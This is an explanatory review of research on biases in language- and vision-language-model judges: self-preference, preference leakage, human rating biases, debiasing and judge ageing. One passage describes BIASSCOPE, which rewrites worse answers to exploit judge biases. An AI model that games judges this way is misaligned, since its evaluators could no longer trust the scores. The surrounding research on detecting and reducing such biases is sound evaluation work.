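A model that gives its own captions the highest grades may be biased, or it may write the best captions. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, developed Philautia-Eval to separate the two explanations. They had 12 VLMs (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ten open models) write a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs. Each model graded all 54,000 captions from 0 to 100, once with human reference captions and once without, for a total of 1,296,000 grades.

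The average grades form a table with a row for each captioning model and a column for each judge. Some judges are much more generous than others. With grades rescaled to between 0 and 1, DeepSeek-VL2 gave an average of 0.82 and Molmo 0.49. Koyama and colleagues therefore standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They then do the same to each row, because some models write better captions than others. The values on the diagonal, where a model judges its own captions, are the self-preference scores.

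Here is an invented example with three models. The values in parentheses are the grades after the columns have the same mean and spread.

| Captions by | Grade from A | Grade from B | Grade from C | Self-preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 (1.22) | 60 (0.71) | 80 (1.22) | 0.71 |
| B | 80 (0.00) | 60 (0.71) | 70 (−1.22) | 1.10 |
| C | 70 (−1.22) | 30 (−1.41) | 75 (0.00) | 1.40 |

In the bottom row, the values in parentheses have a mean of −0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.63. C's value for its own captions is 0.88, or 1.40 standard deviations, above that mean. Model A gives its own captions 90, the highest grade in the table, but C also ranks them first, so A's self-preference score is the lowest. C grades its own captions only 75, but both other judges rank them last.

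Each row averages zero across the 12 judges, so a judge that didn't favor its own captions would score around zero. All 12 models scored above zero, with and without references. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest score, about 3.0 in both conditions. The maximum with 12 judges is √11, or about 3.3, which would require the other 11 to give identical scores, so InternVL2.5-8B was almost the only judge to rate its captions highly.

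GPT-4o's self-preference score was 0.55 with references and 1.08 without. With references, only Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored lower, at 0.49, but Qwen's score rose to 0.93 when Koyama and colleagues excluded LLaVA-1.5, which had graded Qwen's captions extremely low. Without references, two other models scored lower than GPT-4o. References did not reliably reduce self-preference, since Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured its own captions more with references (2.64) than without (1.84).

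These scores show how far a judge's rating of its own captions departs from the other judges' ratings, but not how many points the captions gain. In the example, A's value for its own captions is 0.17 above the row's mean, which becomes a score of 0.71 because the three judges' values are close together. The method also measures quality by the judges' collective ratings, without human grades, so a bias shared by all 12 models, such as overrating detailed captions, would not appear in the scores.

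One of Gemini's captions described some pieces of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most judges scored it lower than usual, but Gemini gave it full marks, compared with an average of 0.76 for its own captions. Koyama and colleagues suspect that models overrate text they assign a high probability, as earlier research found for text-only judges. Gemini may also have misread the photograph the same way twice, in which case hiding the caption's author from the judge would not help.

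Models also favoured related models. Four of the 12 models contain a Qwen language model, and nine of the 12 scores these four gave one another were positive. This was the second-highest level of mutual favour among all possible groups of four. LLaVA-1.5 favoured LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, later models whose developers reused parts of its training data or data generated by its successors. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other, but the reason is unknown because GPT-4o's training data is secret.

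Newer models and reasoning models still show self-preference, at least when they judge text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Each placed its own answer an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, including models whose answers were among the weakest. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared models' verdicts with separate reference judgments, to avoid mistaking quality for bias, and found self-preference in two reasoning models.

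### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that learned from its outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied this in text-only models. They distinguish three ways in which a judge can be related to the model that generated the training data:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because its developers fine-tuned it from the other model or trained it on that model's outputs.
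- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

For the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA-3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B and of Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three models that had written the answers then judged the trained models against one another on two sets of test questions.

If WR(i, j) is the share of comparisons that the student of model i wins when model j is the judge, the preference leakage score is

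PLS = ½ × [(WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i)]

WR(i, i) and WR(i, j) are the win rates that student i gets from its own teacher and from the other judge, and AVG(i, j) is their mean. Suppose each student wins 60% of comparisons when its teacher judges and 40% when the other model judges. Both averages are then 50%, each fraction is (60 − 50)/50, and the score is 20%.

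| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score only measures how far two judges disagree in favour of their own students. If there are no ties and GPT-4o gives its own student 60%, for example, it must give Gemini's student 40%. A score near zero doesn't prove that both judges are fair, because they could share a bias, and a high score doesn't show which judge is biased. The team therefore had three people compare answers to 100 of the questions. Compared with their verdicts, Gemini favoured its own student the most, followed by GPT-4o and then LLaMA. This fits the table, where both pairs with high scores include Gemini.

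Leakage weakened as the judges became less closely related to the students' teacher models. The Mistral students' leakage score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as judges, 8.9% with the closely related GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 2.8% with older models from the same two companies.

Much of the effect came from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits but keep their content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers when prompted to, but a small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A judge can therefore reward traces of its own style in a text without being able to identify the text's source.

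The score also depended on the training method. It was 23.6% for students that copied their teachers' answers, but only 5.2% for students that learned from the teachers' preferences between two answers, through direct preference optimisation. Judges usually influence other models through such preferences, as LLaVA-Critic did when it helped improve LLaVA-OneVision.

### From teacher to student judge

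Both experiments tested models that judged their own text or their students' text, and neither tested a distilled judge. Li, Sun and colleagues examined inheritance in the other direction, where the model that generated the training data had learned from the judge. Their results make it plausible that a judge distilled from GPT-4o would favour GPT-4o's answers and those of models trained on them, but they didn't test this directly.

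Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested part of this directly, again with text only. They trained copies of Mistral-7B on different teachers' verdicts and rationales for the same instructions and answers. They then gave these students pairs of answers to judge, with a deliberately flawed answer by GPT-4 and a better one by another model. The table also shows how often the students agreed with human votes on ordinary chat answers.

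| Teacher | Better answer chosen over GPT-4's flawed one | Agreement with human votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4 | 18.2% | 58.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 56.5% |

Learning from GPT-4 made the judge better at judging ordinary answers but much worse at rejecting GPT-4's flawed answers. A developer who looked only at the last column would have chosen GPT-4 as the teacher without noticing that the judge had become worse at rejecting those flawed answers.

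Favouritism explains only part of the low scores. GPT-4 had written the bad answers to be tempting, and even the untrained model chose them about two thirds of the time. In one example, the GPT-4-trained judge praised an answer's vividness and depth of knowledge but missed that it was off-topic. A judge that favours polished text from any source could make the same mistake. But training on Qwen's verdicts didn't lower the score, so distillation doesn't always cause the fall.

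Rationales can pass on the bias even when the verdicts are sound. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment using only training pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had chosen the same answer. The two students had identical labels but different explanations, and the one trained on GPT-4's explanations still did worse (18.0% against 23.0%). LLaVA-Critic could likewise learn GPT-4o's preferences even from its human-labelled examples, because GPT-4o wrote the rationales for them. A scalar reward model that discards the rationales would not inherit bias from them, but it could still inherit bias from the verdicts.

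A distilled judge can avoid some of its teacher's faults and develop new ones. *JudgeLM* (2023) trained a judge that gave more consistent verdicts than its teacher, GPT-4, partly because of training methods designed to improve consistency. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) found that fine-tuned judges did worse than guessing on adversarial sets, in which the bad answers were superficially attractive, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%.

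For images, GPT-4o showed some self-preference in Philautia-Eval, and GPT-4V rated its own answers highest in VLFeedback, though they may also have been the best. LLaVA-Critic's training data included the VLFeedback ratings. That LLaVA-Critic overrates GPT-4o's captions as a result is only an inference, but it would be easy to test. The 12 judges in Philautia-Eval already include LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the model from which LLaVA-Critic-7B was trained. Adding LLaVA-Critic-7B would show whether training on GPT verdicts raised its grades for GPT-4o's captions relative to those for other models' captions.

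The effect may be small. *MM-CRITIC* (2025) ranked five VLMs by the quality of their critiques, first with GPT-4.1 as the judge and reference critiques from GPT-4o. The ranking stayed the same with references from Gemini and with either GPT-4.1 or Claude as the judge. But the five models may differ too much in quality for a modest bias to change their order. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how strongly text reward models respond to the style of particular language models. Style accounted for about 1% of the variation in the reward rankings on average, but 4% to 16% for some models.

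### What people reward besides accuracy

Human votes on VLM answers have their own biases. *WildVision* (2024) found that users of its arena slightly favoured the longer answer when the lengths differed clearly. *VisionArena* (2024), a collection of 230,000 conversations with VLMs, estimated the influence of style by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, z contains the differences in length, number of headings and other features, and γ measures how much each feature affects the vote. If two models are equally strong and the style term is 0.4, the model with the favoured style wins about 60% of votes. Adjusting for style changed the ranking of models considerably for captions, and some models dropped many places. A judge trained on the raw votes would have learned the style along with the quality.

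It is often unclear whether such a preference is a bias, because a longer caption may contain more useful information and headings can make a long answer easier to read. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examined about 137,000 votes on French text answers and found that bold type and a varied vocabulary were the features most reliably associated with winning. This association can't show whether voters liked the bold type itself or the kind of answer that tends to contain it.

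*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how confidently a model wrote. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the hesitant answers than in the ordinary ones, while experts found fewer. A judge trained on the crowdworkers' labels would learn to rate confident answers as more accurate. Raters of image captions may be less easily misled, since they can check many claims against the picture. But a confident guess about a building's age or a person's job is harder to check. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) also cites evidence that people prefer answers that agree with them.

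Studies disagree on whether model judges favour longer answers more than people do. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual study, people favoured them slightly more than model judges did. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), also multilingual, most of the 12 model judges favoured them more than people did, though only five to seven did for some languages or criteria. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found no preference for length in either its human or its AI labels. A developer therefore can't assume that replacing people with a model will make this bias weaker or stronger.

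Models differ widely in how much they favor formatted answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five text judges pairs of answers with the same content, one with headings, lists or bold type and one in plain prose. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the formatted version 76 percentage points more often than the plain one, and GPT-4o chose it 10 points more often. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, GPT-4o 53% and the other judges 73% to 97%. Two annotators are too few to show what people in general prefer, but the spread among the models suggests that judges distilled from GPT-4o and Gemini could learn quite different preferences.

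Training can also exaggerate a human preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested four text reward models trained on a mixture of preference data. The models favoured vague answers and jargon much more often than people did, but favoured structured answers at a rate closer to the human one. If clear answers in the training pairs tend to contain jargon, a reward model can learn to give jargon high scores because it is easier to detect than clarity.

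### Language, culture and absent people

People mention different things in a picture depending partly on who they are. *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (2024) cites research on captions in seven languages, which found that speakers of different languages highlighted different things, so the captions together covered more of each image. The reference and judged captions in Nebula and Flickr8K's expert-graded set are all in English. A metric trained on them could mark down a caption for mentioning what a speaker of another language would notice first. This risk is inferred from how the metrics use references, and the caption studies didn't measure it.

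*CulturalFrames* (2025) collected ratings and written reasons for generated images that depict cultural practices. In a few cases, one annotator objected to a misrepresentation that another didn't mention, possibly because of their different backgrounds. If their ratings were averaged, the mistake would show up only as a slightly lower score. The written reasons record the mistake itself, which is an argument for collecting them even when the judge will output only a number.

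The people who rate captions may also want different things from the people who use them. In a survey for *Vision-Language Models under Cultural and Inclusive Considerations* (2024), participants rated the helpfulness of cultural information in captions at 4.1 on average and tended to prefer short captions. A judge trained on votes that favour length would push captioning models toward longer captions.

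Assumptions about people in pictures are an unusual case, because models make them when writing captions but penalise them when judging. Madinei and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon all mentioned a person in more than half of their captions of images without people. The eight open VLMs that judged captions in the same study penalised such mentions more heavily than humans did. Agreement with human captions fell from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and again to GPT-6 Astra.

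A judge's biases may therefore depend on whether it learns from the teacher's verdicts or from the text the teacher writes. If a dataset treats the proprietary model's caption as the better one by default, a judge may learn that "someone has set the table" is a good description of a laid table, even though the proprietary model might reject that sentence when comparing two captions. This is still a conjecture for proprietary models, because the study didn't test them as judges.

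### Swapped orders and outputs by the same author

The usual remedy for position bias is to keep only verdicts that agree in both orders, which can greatly change the training data. In Madinei and colleagues' study, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the caption rewritten without people 85% of the time when it came second but only 57% of the time when it came first.

Swapping the order of the answers is a less reliable remedy when a judge has to decide every pair and records a tie whenever its two verdicts conflict. In Soumik's tests, this method raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people on ordinary chat answers from 63.5% to 68.2%. But it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% on pairs with one clearly better answer and one superficially attractive one, because some correct verdicts became ties. Swapping also does not address self-preference, because a judge can favor its own answer in either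 position.

A more direct way to keep self-preference out of the labels is to have one model write both outputs in a pair, so that the teacher can't favour one because of which model wrote it. Madinei and colleagues did this, Lin and colleagues did it with their altered descriptions, and *DT2IT-MRM* did it for most of its pairs. None of them measured the effect on self-preference, and a teacher can still favour whichever output is closer to its own style.

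### Judges from other families and ensembles

When a proprietary model has helped to train a VLM or a judge, a team can evaluate the result with a judge from another model family. The fall in preference leakage from 23.6% to 2.8% suggests that even a distantly related judge may be much safer than the same model. But company names don't reliably show which models are related. Molmo and Eagle2 come from different organisations yet both contain Qwen language models, which a team would learn only from their documentation.

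A model from another family can also help clean the training data. Liu and colleagues added an assistant model, either GPT-3.5 or Qwen2.5-7B, and used the pairs on which it agreed with GPT-4 to filter out doubtful labels. The assistant then looked for serious flaws in both answers and rewrote GPT-4's rationale to account for them. Without these steps, the student judge chose the better answer over GPT-4's flawed one in 18.2% of pairs. With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, filtering the labels alone raised this to 27.4%, and rewriting the rationales alone raised it to 33.5%. Combining the two raised it to 39.1%, so the judge still preferred the flawed answer in most pairs. Its agreement with human votes rose slightly, to 59.8%.

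Koyama and colleagues combined several judges into an ensemble called Pomms, which sums their grades using weights fitted to the human ratings in Nebula. The table starts with GPT-4o alone and adds one model per row. Agreement is Kendall's τ_c multiplied by 100. None of the judges used references for the self-preference scores.

| Judges | Self-preference score | Agreement with people, Nebula | Agreement with people, Flickr8K |
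|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 53.2 | 59.7 |
| + InternVL2.5-8B | 1.31 | 53.5 | 59.7 |
| + Eagle2-9B | 0.45 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| + LLaVA-OneVision-7B | −0.19 | 53.7 | 58.8 |
| + DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.15 | 53.5 | 57.3 |

Koyama and colleagues highlight the five-model version because its self-preference score is closest to zero, but it agreed less with the experts on Flickr8K than GPT-4o did. The three-model version looks like a better compromise, since it more than halved the self-preference score and agreed with people slightly better on both collections. Adding only InternVL2.5-8B, the model with the strongest self-preference, made the bias worse.

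The five-model ensemble gave every model's captions a lower standardised score than that model gave them. For InternVL2.5-8B's captions, the score fell from 3.03 to 0.34. The ensemble overcorrected for LLaVA-OneVision, one of its members, whose captions scored −0.90. An ensemble can't remove a bias that all its members share, and it has to run every model on every caption. Koyama and colleagues suggest distilling the ensemble into one small judge, which would avoid running every model.

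### Instructions, calibration and edited pairs

Telling a judge to be impartial did not reduce its bias toward related models in Li, Sun and colleagues' tests. They had GPT-4 judge human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a model related to it. They measured bias as the rate at which GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model's answer minus the rate at which it wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points without a correction and 18.3 with a warning against self-preference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 15.6. The best method, which estimated the bias on similar labelled examples and subtracted it from new judgments, lowered it to 7.3. This method requires human labels, though far fewer than training a judge would.

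Step-by-step reasoning helped more with formatting. In Soumik's experiment, it reduced Claude Sonnet 4's preference for formatted answers from 68 to 49 percentage points.

Length is easier to control in the training data. Madinei and colleagues grouped their caption pairs by the difference in length. In each group, they kept equal numbers of pairs in which the preferred caption was longer and pairs in which it was shorter, so length no longer predicted the label. Captions from the trained models grew by up to 44% without this step and by an average of 1.3 words with it, which was not a statistically significant change. These models wrote captions rather than judging them, but training a judge on balanced pairs would also not reward it for relying on length.

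Balancing works only for features that someone has thought to check. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for other biases in text judges, starting from a list of known ones. A language model rewrites the worse answer in a pair to appeal to a bias on the list, without correcting the answer. If the judge then chooses that answer, it has to explain why, and the language model searches the explanations for biases not yet on the list. A candidate joins the list only if it raises the judge's error rate on a separate test with objective labels.

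The search found 14 to 48 biases per judge, including preferences for novel information and for answers that exactly match a source's wording. Exploiting them raised error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points. Lai and colleagues also trained judges on preference pairs built from these rewrites, with the original good answer marked as preferred, which reduced the biases. The same approach could work for images, for example with a caption that adds confident but false details about a red fence, as long as a person or an automatic check confirms that the rewritten caption is still the worse one.

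## How a trained judge holds up as models and tasks change

Lin and colleagues argue for training judges without human preference labels partly because the labels become obsolete as models advance and new tasks arise. Old labels remain as accurate as they were, but the outputs that a judge has to assess change. A judge trained on captions that name the wrong animal may have had little practice with a long description that gets a dozen details right and one wrong. It would have the same problem if GPT-4o had labelled the old captions.

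Human-written texts can become outdated faster than human judgments. *StalePO* (2026) describes this problem in machine translation, where companies can't afford new human corrections each time they replace the translation model. Corrections of an old model's output keep much of its wording, so they are typically worse than the new model's translations in most respects and better in only a few. The corrections in RLHF-V and human captions used as references could become outdated in the same way. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o's detailed descriptions already matched or surpassed human-written ones in human votes.

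Judgments about matters of taste may also transfer poorly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that reward models for text chat, trained on successive batches of preferences, were right on about 55% to 60% of pairs in later batches of ordinary chat. For interactive chat, they were right on only 50% to 55%, barely better than guessing. Accuracy on a batch rose once the training data included it. But inconsistent raters would also keep scores low, so outdated training data may not fully explain these results.

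### Older and newer answers to the same questions

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how judges age in a controlled, text-only setting. They had nine open models answer each of 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems with known answers 20 times. The weaker group of models, mostly older, solved 17% to 26% of the problems on a single try, and the stronger group solved 42% to 50%.

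Each preference pair contains a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, so that style doesn't reveal which one is correct. The team built one training set of 70,000 pairs from the weaker models and another from the stronger ones, using the same questions. GPT-4o wrote explanations and verdicts for the pairs, and the team checked the verdicts against the known answers. Three open models then learned to judge by copying the correct explanations, by direct preference optimisation (DPO) on correct and incorrect ones, or by both.

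A verdict counts as correct only if the judge picks the correct answer in both orders, so independent guessing would score 25%. The table shows the judges trained with DPO, tested on questions that were not in their training data.

| Judge | Answers in training | Accuracy on older models' answers | Accuracy on newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| | Older | 39.4% | 33.9% |
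| | Newer | 39.6% | 40.9% |
| | Older, then newer | 40.1% | 37.2% |
| Ministral-8B | None | 33.8% | 29.1% |
| | Older | 56.4% | 54.9% |
| | Newer | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| | Older, then newer | 55.3% | 54.8% |
| Mistral-24B | None | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| | Older | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| | Newer | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| | Older, then newer | 66.8% | 66.1% |

Every judge trained on older answers did worse on newer ones. Untrained models also lost 3 to 5 points, so the newer answers are probably harder to judge. Singh and colleagues take the judges' drop as a sign that they are not future-proof, but a better measure of ageing is how much a judge gains on newer answers when it trains on newer answers instead of older ones. This gain was 4 to 7 points with DPO and ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points across all three training methods.

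Judges trained on newer models' answers lost little when tested on older models' answers, scoring between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on older answers. A team that retrains its judge on current outputs can therefore usually keep using it for old ones.

The team also gave the DPO judges trained on older answers one more pass of training on newer ones. In the paper's listed accuracies, all three judges stayed about 4 points behind those trained only on newer answers, although the paper reports that the extra pass nearly removed the advantage of retraining from scratch for two of them. Ministral-8B's accuracy on newer answers didn't improve at all, and its results on the two kinds of answers became more similar only because it got worse on the older ones. The extra pass took about 1,000 training steps, compared with 2,800 for training from scratch, so a longer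 one might have helped more.

New questions lowered scores more than new answers did. The trained Mistral-24B judge scored 79.1% on newer answers to questions from its training data, but 69.7% when the questions were new too. The untrained model did about equally well on both sets of questions, so the new ones were not harder. The judge may have learned some of the solutions during training, which would help it recognise a correct answer without checking the reasoning.

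On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 14 fields, the effects were smaller. Judges trained on older answers lost at most 1.8 points on newer ones, and training on newer answers added 1.3 to 4.4 points. A judge of factual answers may therefore stay useful longer than a judge of long chains of reasoning.

All the labels in this study came from known answers, so no rater or teacher could have become outdated. The judges still became outdated because the answers and questions changed. Distilled and human labels for the same pairs should therefore lose value at a similar rate, except that distilled labels also reflect the teacher's limitations. GPT-4V misread some of the images in VLFeedback, and a newer model could probably correct many of those labels. If a new group of people redid the human labels, they would mostly make the same decisions as the first group.

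### Judges as classifiers for one task

A judge can also fail when it is asked to judge in a different way from how it was trained. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* tested four early text judges on one another's test sets in 2024. JudgeLM, trained to compare two answers, was right on 82% of its own test pairs. Prometheus, trained to grade single answers, was right on only 25% of them, or 54% when it graded each answer separately and the grades were compared. On Prometheus's own test, its grades correlated with the reference grades at 0.86, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4's and 0.40 for JudgeLM's.

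Changing the instructions hardly helped. Auto-J, another of the judges, was 59.6% accurate with its usual general prompt and 58.3% accurate when the researchers asked it to check answers only for factual errors. JudgeLM and the fourth judge, PandaLM, kept to their usual format when asked to explain their reasoning before the verdict.

The researchers think this happened because fine-tuning had turned the judges into classifiers for one task. To test this, they trained DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller that can't generate text, on the same data. It reached 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, nearly as high as JudgeLM itself, and a correlation of 0.84 on Prometheus's test. It did much worse than the original judge only on Auto-J's test, possibly because many of its texts were too long for DeBERTa. So on most of these tests, the ability to write and follow instructions added little to a judge's accuracy.

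The researchers partly remedied this by sending GPT-4 the half of the cases in which the fine-tuned judge was less certain. To estimate certainty, they measured how uncertain the judge was about each word of its output and subtracted the uncertainty of the model it was built from. JudgeLM's average score over four tests rose from 69.7 to 77.5, close to GPT-4's 78.9. The method works only while the proprietary model is available, and OpenAI has since retired the version of GPT-4 the researchers used.

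Later judges that reason before giving a verdict have overcome some of this. *Flex-Judge* (2025) trained a judge on a small amount of text-only reasoning, and the judge could then evaluate images and videos in several formats. It matched or outperformed commercial models and judges with extensive multimodal training, so it probably learned more than how to classify one kind of input.

Reasoning doesn't stop a judge from ageing, however, since the judges in the shelf-life study learned from written explanations and still did worse on new questions. What the training rewards also matters. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), rewarding sound explanations as well as correct verdicts improved two text judges by more than 7% on JudgeBench, a difficult reasoning test. Rewarding the explanations alone led to verdicts that contradicted them. In *OSReward* (2026), which tested judges of AI agents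 that operate computers, more reasoning raised the weakest judge's score by a few points but hardly helped the best judges.

### Short-caption metrics on long captions

Captions have changed more than most model outputs. Those in Polaris average 9.4 words, while current VLMs often write more than 100. To test metrics on long captions, *VELA* introduced LongCap-Arena, for which 1,020 people made 32,246 judgments of captions by ten models. They gave separate grades for descriptiveness (how much of the image the caption covers), relevance (whether its details are right) and fluency. The table shows the metrics' correlations with these grades on the two parts of the test, as τ_c multiplied by 100.

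| Metric | Descriptiveness, part A | Descriptiveness, part B | Relevance, part A | Relevance, part B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 24.5 | 27.3 | 18.6 | 22.5 |
| RefPAC-S | 22.6 | 40.7 | 19.1 | 29.2 |
| Polos | 28.5 | 41.1 | 18.1 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o without references | 54.1 | 43.6 | 36.8 | 37.3 |
| VELA | 56.4 | 54.0 | 40.0 | 52.3 |

Polos had a correlation of 57.8 on Polaris, but on long captions it detected wrong details no better than CLIPScore and worse than RefPAC-S. Neither of those metrics learned from human grades, so training on human grades gave Polos no advantage at this task. The cause may be CLIP's 77-token limit rather than the grades, because Polos can't find an error beyond that limit, however good its training labels are.

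VELA changed both the labels and the model. It uses a version of CLIP for longer texts and a language model with three billion parameters, and it was trained on grades from LongCap-Arena. Its lead therefore doesn't show how much the new labels contributed, and part of it may come from having the same annotators grade the training and test data.

CapArena is a test that none of the judges had trained on. Cheng and colleagues first asked annotators to grade detailed captions from 1 to 5, but the grades were too inconsistent because most captions covered the main content and differed only in details. They then asked annotators to compare captions in pairs, and collected 6,522 comparisons of captions written by 14 VLMs and by people. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the annotators, including on ties, and how well its ranking of the models matched theirs.

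| Judge | Same verdict as people | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| A second annotator | 68.3% | – |
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 0.93 |
| LLaVA-Critic | 60.9% | 0.90 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60.6% | 0.92 |
| Always choosing the longer caption | 58.5% | 0.71 |
| Polos | 47.9% | 0.42 |
| CLIPScore | 32.5% | −0.57 |

Polos did worse than a rule that always prefers the longer caption. LLaVA-Critic transferred better but barely beat its base model, LLaVA-OneVision. LLaVA-Critic's training on GPT verdicts seems to have added almost nothing for this task, and most of the result comes from its general ability as a VLM. This fits its weak results on other unfamiliar tasks in MM-RLHF's test.

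There is less evidence about how judges handle unfamiliar images. The self-trained judge from Lin and colleagues got worse on the more varied images in NoCaps. CapArena consists mostly of everyday scenes and doesn't cover artwork or medical images, so a good score on it doesn't guarantee that a judge will work well on medical scans.

### What it costs to renew the labels

New human labels require nearly as much work as the old ones, since people have to read the new outputs from the beginning. Each comparison in CapArena took 142 seconds on average, or about 257 hours in total, and MM-RLHF took more than 50 annotators two months. The work also gets harder as models improve. CapArena's annotators agreed with each other on 81% of pairs when the models differed greatly in quality, but on only 62% when the models were most similar.

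A teacher can label new outputs much more cheaply than people can. CapArena's automatic version has GPT-4o compare a model's captions of 600 images with those of three other models. The 1,800 verdicts cost $4 and would take people 71 hours at the pace of CapArena's annotators. But the teacher, too, is less reliable on close cases. GPT-4o agreed with people on 74% of the easiest pairs and 56% of the hardest.

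The price reported for VLFeedback, $0.004 per instruction, is doubtful. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists GPT-4V at $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those prices, $0.004 pays for at most 133 output tokens, too few for twelve ratings with explanations. But even at ten times the reported price, the whole dataset would have cost only about $3,300.

Lin and colleagues used 400 hours on graphics processors for four rounds of self-training, so another round should take about 100. Because the same Llama model wrote the answers in every round, their experiment shows a judge getting better at judging one model's answers but doesn't test whether it can keep up with newer models. For that, a team would have to start again with a newer VLM, and the results on NoCaps suggest that it should also add more varied images. The processor time would depend on the new model's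 size.

### When the teacher is retired

Proprietary models used as teachers don't stay available. OpenAI shut down GPT-4V, a preview model that labelled VLFeedback and the training data for Prometheus-Vision, on December 6, 2024, the year both papers came out. The first version of GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a shutdown date of October 23, 2026. OpenAI will shut down the August and November 2024 versions on January 14, 2027, with three months' notice, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance requires less. GPT-5.2, the teacher in *DT2IT-MRM*, is not yet on the list of scheduled shutdowns.

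The old labels and the student judges remain usable after a shutdown. But a team can no longer extend the collection with the same teacher, or check whether a doubtful verdict came from the order of the answers or the wording of the prompt. Benchmarks that use the model as a judge, such as CapArena's automatic version, will need a different judge after January 14, and their new scores may not be comparable with the old ones. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated access after a shutdown, but few academic teams are likely to do so.

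Even the original teacher would not give identical labels on a second run. In *OSReward*, asking the same judges again changed 6% to 9% of their verdicts. Human labelling can't be repeated exactly either, since the annotators move on, but new annotators can follow the old guidelines and relabel some of the old pairs to show how far their standards differ. A team can compare a teacher with its replacement in the same way, by having both label a few hundred of the same pairs, though a proprietary teacher, unlike an open one, has to do this before its shutdown date.
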